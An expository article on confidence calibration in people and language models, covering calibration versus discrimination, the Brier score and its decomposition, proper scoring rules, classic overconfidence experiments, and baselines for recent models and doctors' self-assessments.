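# Human confidence calibration and what it teaches about training AI systems to judge their own work

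## Confidence, accuracy and how the match between them is measured

Confidence calibration is the match between how sure someone is of being right and how often they are right. It matters when people have to act on work they can't fully check. For example, a doctor might put a patient's chance of pneumonia at 70%, or an AI coding model might submit a patch marked 90% likely to work. Whoever receives the diagnosis or the patch must decide whether to rely on it, check it or send it back. The number helps with that decision only if estimates of 90% turn out to be right about nine times in ten.

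In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed attaching such a number to every weather prediction to show how much weight it deserved. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early review of the field, recounts his proposal. Researchers have since tested or trained weather forecasters, doctors, students and intelligence analysts in assigning such numbers. AI developers now face the same problem because their models increasingly report on their own work.

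### Calibration and discrimination

A stated confidence is a probability that a person or a model reports, as a number ("70% sure") or in words ("probably"). People are well calibrated if, over many claims, the share that turns out true equals the probability they gave. For example, 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence are true. If 70% of those claims are true, they are overconfident, and if 95% are true, they are underconfident. Over a set of claims, overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share of claims that are true.

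Calibration is a property of a set of claims, not a single claim. If a person gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and it turns out to be false, the probability was not necessarily mistaken, since three in ten such claims should be false. Lichtenstein and colleagues contrast this with a judge who gives 0.7 to ten thousand independent claims, of which only 25 are true, and who is clearly miscalibrated. Most real cases fall between these two, so measuring calibration requires many answers.

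Researchers usually plot a calibration curve. They collect many stated probabilities whose outcomes are known, sort them into groups (everything from 0.60 to 0.69, say), and graph the share that were correct in each group against the group's average confidence. With perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal. When people rate their own answers, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence.

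Well-calibrated predictions can still be useless. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) retells an example from the psychologists Liberman and Tversky, in which a doctor gives every baby a 50% chance of being a boy. About half of babies are boys, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated. But the parents learn nothing, because the doctor gives the same number for boys and girls. The doctor has reported only the base rate, the overall share of cases in which the event happens.

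The doctor lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (or, for events, those that happen from those that don't). Stone and Opel compare this doctor with a second one, who often gives a 0% or 100% chance of a boy and is often wrong. The second doctor is overconfident, but babies given a 100% chance are much more likely to be boys than babies given a 0% chance. That makes the second doctor more useful to someone buying baby clothes, despite being badly calibrated.

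The two faults also differ in how easily an outsider can repair them. If a worker's "90%" has meant 75% for years, the employer can simply read 75% whenever the worker says 90%. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert make this point about forecasts: statistical correction can in principle always fix the calibration, but it can't add discrimination. No relabelling would turn the first doctor's string of 50s into information about a particular baby. (The repair does need a track record, and it assumes that the worker's habits and the kind of work stay roughly the same.)

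Meteorologists usually call calibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". Psychologists who study people's knowledge of their own minds call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity".

### The Brier score and its three parts

The most common single measure of stated probabilities comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters would pay more attention to the scoring system than to the weather, and "hedge" their forecasts to get good marks. To discourage this, he proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averaging over all cases. Lower scores are better. A claim made with probability 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A person who always says 0.5 scores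 0.25 whatever happens.

In this form the score runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score, so scores in his paper and some later ones run from 0 to 2.

A single average doesn't tell anyone what to fix. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it, and Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives the split for a single kind of event. Group the N cases by stated probability. Group k has n_k cases, a stated probability f_k and a share right o_k, and the share right over all cases is o. Then

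Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the calibration error, the squared gap between the person's stated confidence and the success rate in each group. The second is discrimination, which grows as the groups' success rates move away from the overall rate. It is subtracted, so more discrimination lowers the score. The last term is the variability of the outcomes, which is largest when half the cases succeed and zero when all or none do.

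Suppose a worker, human or machine, hands in 100 pieces of work and gives each one of two ratings.

| Stated confidence | Submissions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 |
| All (mean 0.78) | 100 | 57 | 0.57 |

Mean confidence is 0.78 and the share of correct submissions is 0.57, so overconfidence is 0.21. A manager who trusted the ratings would expect 6 failures among the 60 submissions rated 0.9, but would see 15.

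For the Brier score, the 45 successes at 0.9 cost 0.01 each and the 15 failures cost 0.81 each, which comes to 12.6. The 12 successes at 0.6 cost 0.16 each and the 28 failures 0.36 each, which comes to 12.0. The total is 24.6 over 100 submissions, so the score is 0.246. The three parts are:

- calibration error: 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.75)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.30)² = 0.0495
- discrimination: 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.57)² + 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.57)² = 0.0486
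- variability: 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.2451

and 0.0495 − 0.0486 + 0.2451 = 0.246.

The worker can tell good submissions from bad ones to a useful degree, but overconfidence worsens the score by almost exactly as much as that ability improves it. Someone with no insight into individual submissions, who wrote 0.57 on all of them, would have scored 0.2451, slightly better than the worker's 0.246. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses both effects as differences between three scores. Replacing the worker's 0.9 with 0.75 and the 0.6 with 0.30 lowers the score to 0.1965. The calibration error is the original score minus this corrected score (0.246 − 0.1965), and the discrimination is the base-rate score minus the corrected score (0.2451 − 0.1965).

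*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) defines two other measures, for both people and models, that are often used in work on AI systems. Expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between confidence and the share of right answers across the groups, without squaring. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.21, the same as the overconfidence, because confidence was too high in both groups. If it had been too high in one and too low in the other, the two errors would have partly cancelled in the overconfidence figure but not in the calibration error. The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss,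 and 1 is perfect. The worker in the example gets 0.72. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so relabelling 0.9 as 0.75 and 0.6 as 0.30 doesn't change it.

Brier scores from different sets of cases are easy to misread. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, A with a score of 0.13 and B with a much worse score of 0.23. Only 10% of A's patients had the disease, against 45% of B's. The variability terms, which are the scores each would have got by giving every patient the base rate, are therefore 0.09 for A and 0.2475 for B. Measured against these, A did worse than the base rate and B did better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, accordingly treat scores as directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same cases.

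Weather forecasters don't control how often it rains, but people who rate their own work do affect how often that work is right. In a quiz with two options, where people pick an answer and then rate it between 0.5 and 1, Lichtenstein and colleagues interpreted the variability term as a measure of knowledge. That interpretation fails for open-ended work, where a worker can easily be right less than half the time, because the term shrinks again as the success rate falls further below half. A worker who fails every task and rates every submission 0 gets a perfect Brier score, so the score for a set of self-ratings should be reported with the success rate.

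### Why an honest report scores best

Brier wanted a score that nobody could improve by writing down something other than what they believed. Let p be the probability that a worker really gives to the submission being right, and q the probability that the worker reports. By the worker's own lights, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only at q = p, so the honest report has the smallest expected loss.

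A scoring rule with this property is called "proper". Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call it strictly proper if the true belief is the only report that gets the best expected score, as with the Brier score. A small change to a rule can remove the property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome instead of the squared difference, a worker who believes 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties for those reports are 0.21 and 0.30, so the worker does better by reporting 0.7.

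Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is a proper rule, so people get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what happened. A false claim made with 100% confidence therefore receives an infinite penalty, whereas the Brier penalty is at most 1. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the two rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. The choice between them depends on how much a confident error matters for the task.

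The proof is only about reporting a belief, and the belief itself may be wrong. The worker in the example may sincerely have believed 0.9 when the right number was 0.75. The proof also assumes that the worker cares only about the score, so it doesn't account for an employee who overstates their confidence because they expect a promotion for sounding sure.

### How a language model states its confidence

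A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the first and largest stage of training as practice at predicting the next token across enormous amounts of text. After this stage, a model can state a confidence when a user asks by writing "90%" or "I'm fairly sure", which it generates in the same way as any other text. Practice at predicting text does not directly check whether the answers that come with "90%" are right nine times in ten.

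Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without relying on what it writes about itself. Steyvers and Peters describe one method in which the model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is true, and the researcher records the probability the model gives to the token "true". Another method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. These estimates may differ from the confidence the model states. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two goals: that stated confidence match accuracy, and that it match the model's internal uncertainty. A model could meet the second goal and miss the first if it faithfully reported misplaced internal certainty. Calibration here always means the match between confidence and accuracy.

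After the text-prediction stage, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning. Each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained to approximate human preferences between answers. For mathematics and code, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, it can come from an automatic checker that gives +1 for a correct result and −1 for an incorrect one. Such a checker gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound solution, and the model's stated confidence does not affect the reward unless the developers choose to score it too.

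## Measuring the starting point in people and in language models

Before developers try to improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence, they have to measure it, as an employer would with a new analyst. To establish a baseline, they give the model or analyst a set of tasks with known answers, ask for a stated confidence on each, and give no feedback until the end.

### Choosing the tasks and counting them

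The tasks should be a random draw from the work the person or model will do, including the hard cases. Overconfidence varies so much with difficulty that a baseline measured on easy tasks is a poor estimate of overconfidence on hard ones.

There also have to be enough of them. Suppose a worker succeeds on 35 of 100 tasks. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.093,

or about 9 points either way, so the worker's long-run success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 26% to 44%. If average stated confidence was 45%, the worker might be overconfident by 1 point or by 19. Four times as many tasks halve the margin. A calibration curve needs more still, since splitting the 100 tasks into five groups of 20 leaves a margin of about 20 points on each group. And if a trainer compares 100 tasks before a course with 100 different ones after it, the margin on the difference is about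 13 points, so a course that removed 10 points of overconfidence could easily look like a failure.

Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, asks for hundreds of judgments. Asking a model the same 100 questions ten times is not a substitute for asking it 1,000 different questions, because repetition averages out the model's variation from run to run but not the luck of which questions were chosen.

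Wrong answer keys can also distort a baseline, because a correct answer that the key marks wrong looks like overconfidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a key that credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, although the model's answer of eight was correct. Fixing such errors, along with over-strict matching of names, raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet.

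A baseline report should give overconfidence and discrimination separately. Discrimination can be measured only if the worker gets some answers wrong. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a discrimination score (AUC) of 0.919 for GPT-5 on 108 questions, but no usable figure for the stronger GPT-5.5 because the test was too easy for it. AUC depends partly on how well the worker does the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) therefore uses a ratio that compares a model's discrimination with that of an ideal judge who does the task equally well. GPT-5 had the highest ratio of the models tested, but all of them fell short of the ideal.

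### The classic experiments on people

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how often people were right about the answers they felt surest of. According to Plous, participants answered hundreds of general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only 70 to 85% of the time.

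To test whether people were overconfident because they misunderstood percentages, the researchers asked them to judge which of two causes of death was more common and state the odds that they were right. People were still overconfident. At odds of 100:1 they were right 73% of the time, and at odds between 10,000:1 and 1,000,000:1 they were right 85 to 90% of the time. A twenty-minute lecture on odds and probabilities didn't fix this. People weren't just being careless with their numbers either, since 39 of 42 were willing to bet money on answers they had rated at 50:1 or better. When the researchers played out such bets with another group, 13 of 19 people accepted. They were wrong on 12% of those answers, while odds of 50:1 imply an error rate of about 2%, and all of them would have lost money if the researchers had collected.

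People are also overconfident when their confidence is less extreme. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, gave 200 two-choice questions to 71 people who had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10 points, and all but five were overconfident. About half had received three pages of instructions explaining calibration with worked examples, and they did no better than the rest.

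According to Plous, Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment on professional judgment had 8 clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and 6 undergraduates read a real case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same five-option questions about the patient. After the first part, they were right 26% of the time and 33% confident. Confidence kept rising as they read more, but accuracy didn't improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. The psychologists did no better than the students. Letting a worker gather more material before rating an answer may therefore raise the rating without improving the answer.

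Philip Tetlock followed political experts for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts made more than 80,000 forecasts of things like elections, wars and economic growth. They too were overconfident on average, and simple statistical rules beat them. The experts were forecasting real events in their own line of work, so overconfidence isn't confined to trivia questions.

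### The hard-easy effect

Overconfidence grows as tasks get harder, and people are often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern researchers call the hard-easy effect. In one 1977 experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to judge whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. People were right 53% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 68%. Across Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's studies, the gap closed at about 80% accuracy, and above that people tended to be underconfident.

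This early work exaggerated the effect because the researchers called a question hard if many of the participants got it wrong. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, set the difficulty in advance. Most of their 500 questions asked things like which of two cities has more people, and a question counted as hard if the two numbers were close together. The effect was still there. To measure it, they divided the change in average confidence between the hard and easy questions by the change in accuracy. The result is 1 if confidence changes as much as accuracy does, and 0 if confidence stays the same. Untrained people averaged 0.37, while eight researchers who studied overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, averaged 0.60. These experts had also overcorrected and were underconfident by about 7 points, while the untrained group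 was overconfident by about 6.

It can be misleading to say that one group is better calibrated than another, because either could look well calibrated on a test of the right difficulty. The study estimates that the untrained people would have shown no overconfidence on a test where they got 78% right, and the experts on a test where they got 58% right.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

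"Overconfidence" covers three errors, which Don Moore and Paul Healy separated in 2008. An analyst overestimates her performance if she thinks she solved 15 of 20 cases when she solved 12. Her error is overplacement if she thinks she is one of the best in the office but is average. It is overprecision, or excessive certainty about what she believes, if she gives ranges, such as 40 to 50 for some figure, that she is 90% sure contain the truth, but only half of them do.

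These errors don't always occur together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores yet rank themselves below other people. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed. She has underestimated her score and is too certain of the estimate. They also point out that a confidence rating on a single answer can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right. Separating the two requires asking for an estimate of the total score and how certain the worker is of it.

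### Trick questions, noise and the Dunning-Kruger dispute

Some psychologists think the classic experiments created much of the overconfidence they reported. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that people answer quiz questions by using clues that usually work. For example, a city with a top football team is usually bigger than one without. People who write quizzes like surprising answers, so they pick the exceptions, and the clue then fails far more often than in everyday life. In their experiment, German students were overconfident by nearly 14 points on a typical set of quiz questions. When the students instead compared German cities drawn at random, their overconfidence was about zero.

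The random questions were also easier, so the hard-easy effect may have contributed to the difference. Peter Juslin and colleagues reviewed the two-choice studies in 2000 and concluded that difficulty could not account for all of it. They also argued that most of the hard-easy effect is a statistical artefact.

The artefact comes from noise. Someone who gets 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, but has only a rough sense of which are which, might average 82% confidence on the easy ones and 68% on the hard ones. They look underconfident by 8 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 8 on the hard ones, yet with equal numbers of each, their average confidence equals their accuracy. Statisticians call this pull towards the middle regression to the mean, and Michael and colleagues consider it the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. Such noise can explain why confidence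 varies too little with difficulty, but not why it would be too high on average over a fair sample of tasks.

The same dispute surrounds the Dunning-Kruger effect. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that students who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic ranked on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. They argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice that they lack it. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller replied in 2002 that regression to the mean, plus a general tendency to think oneself above average, predicts much the same pattern. If everybody guessed the 62nd percentile regardless of ability, the bottom quarter would overrate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter would underrate themselves by about 25, with no difference in self-insight. Some of the people at the bottom were also unlucky.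 One way to remove that luck is to sort people by their scores on one half of the test and compare their estimates with their scores on the other half.

Weak performers do often overrate themselves, which is what a manager needs to know, but researchers dispute whether they have less insight into their own performance than others do. The same caution applies to *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which tested six models on questions about 37 programming languages and found that the weaker models overestimated themselves most. That pattern would also appear if all the models reported similar confidence.

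The two objections don't account for all of the human overconfidence. When people give a range for an unknown quantity, they make it much too narrow. Plous cites a review of nearly 15,000 judgments in which ranges that people were 98% sure of contained the true answer 68% of the time. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, likewise summarise the human research as showing little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot on ranges. Trick questions also don't explain the overconfidence of 10 to 15 points that Lee Ross and colleagues found when people predicted their own and others' behaviour, in studies also cited by Plous. The objections do weaken any claim that people are overconfident by a fixed amount, and they are the best argument for drawing baseline tasks at random from real work.

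### People and models on the same questions

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough direct comparison. In five studies, people and chatbots predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what sketches showed, and answered two sets of trivia questions. They rated their confidence in each answer and also estimated their total score. The table gives the results for the sketches (164 people) and the first trivia set (110 people), with estimates made after the task.

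| Task and judge | Right | Own estimate | Overconfidence (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 62% | 64% | +2 | 0.79 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 63% | 80% | +18 | 0.76 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 72% | +67 | 0.74 |
| Trivia: people | 52% | 44% | −8 | 0.50 |
| Trivia: GPT-4o | 63% | 78% | +15 | 0.57 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | 75% | +30 | 0.62 |
| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 68% | −5 | 0.65 |
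| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 62% | +2 | 0.48 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash identified very few of the sketches correctly but thought it had got most of them right. Its confidence ratings still separated its right guesses from its wrong ones nearly as well as people's did, though this AUC is imprecise because it got so few right. On the trivia, people's ratings were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and three of the four models did somewhat better. Neither people nor models discriminated well on trivia or football. People and ChatGPT mostly had trouble with the same sketches, but there was no such agreement on the trivia. A developer therefore can't rely on human intuition to decide which tasks are hard for a model.

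Older models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much less than people did. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) asked 87 volunteers 60 questions about Japan, and put the same questions to GPT-4, a 2023 model, 87 times. People's accuracy fell from 73% on two-choice questions to 52% on open-ended ones, and their confidence fell from 72% to 56%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87% to 78%, but its confidence fell only from 95% to 93%. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, also found GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 less sensitive to difficulty than people.

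Later models look better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 private four-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. One volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, so the spread among models is the more useful result.

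### Baselines for newer models

The models in these comparisons are all older than the leading ones of late 2026. Studies without human participants have tested somewhat newer models and found several of the same patterns seen in people. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They also built a test whose difficulty is known exactly. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which that person will die, and states how likely the guess is to be correct to within a certain number of years. The models averaged 34% confidence that their guesses were within one year, when the true chance was 10%, and 81% confidence that they were within 20 years, when the true chance was 92%. The hard-easy effect was much weaker in "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

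Language models are also overprecise. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for 99% confidence intervals on estimation questions. The intervals contained the answer 65% of the time, which is close to the human figure, although the questions were different.

Studies have found both underconfidence and overconfidence in the newest models. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about how land has changed, using satellite records. On questions they could answer by calculating from the records, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 71% confidence and was right 94% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 88% and was right 95% of the time. Both were also underconfident on the harder questions that needed a map. Gemini 3 Flash, an older and smaller model, reported 91% confidence on the map questions and got 66% right. The AUC was 0.79 for Opus 5.5, 0.78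 for Astra and 0.67 for Gemini 3 Flash. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight of its models overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images. Even Claude Sonnet 5 was 10 points too confident.

The hard-easy effect may account for much of that contrast, since no model got more than 64% right on MMMU-Pro, but it can't explain all of it. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 82% of the time, a level at which people tend to be well calibrated, yet it reported about 98% confidence on almost everything. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions when the evidence was easy to find. There are signs that calibration differs between developers. Several Claude models have leaned towards underconfidence, including Opus 5 when it graded its own coding work in *AgentTime* (2026),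 though Sonnet 5's result shows that not all of them do.

On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is almost useless for judging whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to work out which of several answers a teenager had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88% confidence and GPT-5.6 Sol 62%, but Gemini was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, and Sol's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. Fable 5's was only weakly related. A user who saw confidences of 88% and 62% would have learned mainly which model had given each answer, so each model needs its own baseline on each kind of work.

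## Asking about overall ability or about a single piece of work

Most of the baselines above came from asking people and models how sure they were of one answer at a time. Employers and licensing bodies often ask people for a global self-assessment, a judgement of their overall ability in a field. American doctors, for example, rely on such judgements when they choose their own continuing education, which works only if they know where they are weak. A developer could likewise ask a model how good it is at fixing bugs instead of asking about every patch.

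Psychologists also call the two kinds of judgement "global" and "local" metacognition, the terms that Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, use.

### Doctors' ratings of their own ability

Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, reviewed the evidence on whether doctors know where they are weak. They searched medical and psychological databases for studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an exam, an observed procedure or a supervisor's rating. They found 1,083 articles and kept 17 after removing duplicates and screening the titles, abstracts and full texts.

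To qualify, a study had to use repeatable measures, and at least half its participants had to be practising doctors, residents (doctors training in a specialty) or similar professionals. It also had to come from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia or New Zealand. The reviewers left out medical students, as well as doctors' beliefs about their patients.

Three of the studies used two outside measures each, which made 20 comparisons. In 7 of them, higher self-ratings went with better results. In the other 13, the relationship was weak, absent or inverse. Davis and colleagues don't divide the 13 any further, but their tables give a clear inverse correlation for only one. These are some of the correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

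| Participants | What they rated | Outside measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Confidence in injecting a knee | Injecting a simulated knee | −0.25 |
| 62 US residents | Skill at appraising research | Appraising a sample article | 0.15 |
| 67 New Zealand GPs | Knowledge of three common conditions | True-false tests | 0.19 to 0.21 |
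| 41 US residents | Skill with the psychological side of medicine | Ratings by teaching staff | 0.29 to 0.50 |

The division into 7 and 13 is rough. One of the 7 "positive" comparisons comes from a study of 55 Canadian doctors, in which those who rated themselves more sensitive to patients' emotions were less accurate at diagnosing distress.

The review's best-known finding, that self-assessment was least accurate among the least skilled and the most confident, has weak support. Residents in the bottom quarter on a family-medicine exam predicted their scores poorly, and newly qualified British doctors judged themselves less accurately on the skills they performed badly. Regression to the mean and bad luck would produce some of that pattern, as in the Dunning-Kruger dispute. The knee-injection study is better evidence that confidence can mislead, but that evidence is a single modest correlation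 in 93 people.

*Resident Self-Other Assessor Agreement* (Lipsett, Harris and Downing, 2011) looked at the same question in 62 surgical residents at Johns Hopkins University. Over a year, nurses, fellow residents and senior doctors rated each resident from 1 to 5 on specific skills and overall, and the residents rated themselves on the same scale. Overall, the bottom quarter overrated themselves by 1.2 to 1.5 points, depending on who rated them. Even the top quarter overrated themselves, by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

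On the specific skills, the bottom quarter of residents still overrated themselves, mainly on communication, teamwork and professionalism, but the top quarter underrated themselves. Added up across the skills, the bottom quarter's self-ratings were 5.1 points above the nurses' ratings but only 0.4 above the senior doctors'. The top quarter's self-ratings were below every group's ratings, by 2.0 to 2.6 points. The bottom quarter's net error was therefore larger than the top quarter's when measured against the nurses' ratings, but smaller when measured against the senior doctors'.

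### Noticing when to slow down

Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, who study medical education, argued that this research was measuring the wrong thing. A doctor has to decide whether to treat the patient in front of her now, slow down, look something up or refer the patient to a specialist. She rarely has to judge how good she is at medicine, or even at cardiology. She could have no idea how she ranks among her colleagues and still practise safely, as long as she notices when a case is becoming too difficult for her.

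The ability that matters here is what Eva and Regehr call self-monitoring, which means noticing, while working on a case, that one may be wrong and acting on it. It depends on discrimination, as defined earlier. Even a perfect global self-assessment gives a doctor only a base rate, which doesn't identify the patients who need more care.

In *Knowing when to look it up*, Eva and Regehr (2007) gave volunteers general-knowledge questions on a computer. The volunteers first answered only the questions they felt confident about, then went back and guessed at the rest. They also estimated how many questions they would get right or had got right. People took longer over questions they went on to get wrong and avoided questions they were likely to miss. When they could choose between subject areas, they picked them in an order that fitted their accuracy. In two further studies, reported in *Exploring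 the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*, Eva and Regehr (2011) again found that overall self-assessments correlated poorly with performance. But performance was strongly related to whether people answered or deferred a question, how long they took to decide, and how confident they said they were in each answer.

These trivia quizzes had nothing at stake, but the same signs appear, more faintly, on an exam that decides careers. When 3,597 candidates took a Canadian medical licensing exam of 196 multiple-choice questions, the computer logged how long they spent on each question, whether they flagged it for review, and whether they changed their first answer.

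| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the question | 56.5 seconds | 68.3 seconds |
| Flagged for another look | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Answer changed | 8.4% | 24.0% |

All three differences were larger among the stronger candidates. With so many candidates, the differences are clearly real, but they do little to identify wrong answers. Candidates left 90% of their wrong first answers unflagged and 76% unchanged. Used as a confidence rating, the flag would have an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than chance, and changing the answer would have an AUC of about 0.58. A flag is only a reminder, so the candidates probably knew more than their flags show. If workers behaved like these candidates, an employer who relied on them to speak up when unsure would miss most of their errors. Asking for a numerical confidence rating on every piece of work at least doesn't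 depend on the worker deciding to speak up.

People are also poor at judging how well they monitor their own performance. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, asked people how good they were at this, then had them rate their confidence in each answer on a visual task and a reasoning test. Those who thought they were good at monitoring tended to be worse at it. They were also more confident in general and scored lower on the tests. There is therefore little point in asking an analyst whether she is well calibrated.

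### Objections to both kinds of research

A low correlation between self-ratings and outside ratings may be due to flaws in the outside ratings. If half the variation in each set of ratings is noise, the observed correlation will be half of what it would be without the noise. Davis and colleagues cite a review of student self-assessment across several disciplines that found an average correlation of 0.39. Under that assumption, the correlation without noise would be 0.78. Ward, Gruppen and Regehr (2002), in *Measuring Self-assessment*, had already called for more reliable outside standards. Only one of the 17 studies that Davis and colleagues reviewed mentions hiding the self-ratings from the outside judges.

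Noise can't be the whole explanation. Lipsett and colleagues had about 21 raters per resident and reported high agreement among them, but residents' self-ratings of specific skills correlated only 0.25 to 0.49 with other people's ratings. Noise also doesn't explain why all four quartiles of residents overrated themselves overall.

Ward and colleagues also wanted results about individuals, because a correlation across a group can hide what each person knows. Suppose two doctors rate their own stitching and injections from 1 to 5. Anna gives herself 5 for stitching and 4 for injections, and Ben gives himself 3 and 2. Both are right that they stitch better than they inject, but Ben is modest and is better than Anna at both. On each skill, the worse doctor has the higher self-rating, even though both doctors ranked their own skills correctly. Asking each person which of their own skills is weaker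 avoids this problem.

A simpler flaw is that much of the research on doctors measured confidence on scales with labels like "somewhat confident". Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, point out that nobody can say whether a "somewhat confident" doctor is overconfident, because the phrase doesn't correspond to any success rate. These studies can show whether the more confident doctors were better, but usually not whether the doctors were calibrated.

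People who monitor themselves don't always act on their doubts. Fraundorf and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes failed to seek help even when their confidence was low, perhaps because asking takes time and can look bad. People also seem to monitor themselves less well when they know less about the subject, which is when they most need to. In *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* (2020), 428 of the 532 students (80%) who consistently met the standard for medical knowledge also monitored themselves consistently, compared with 17 of the 46 (37%) whose knowledge was improving.

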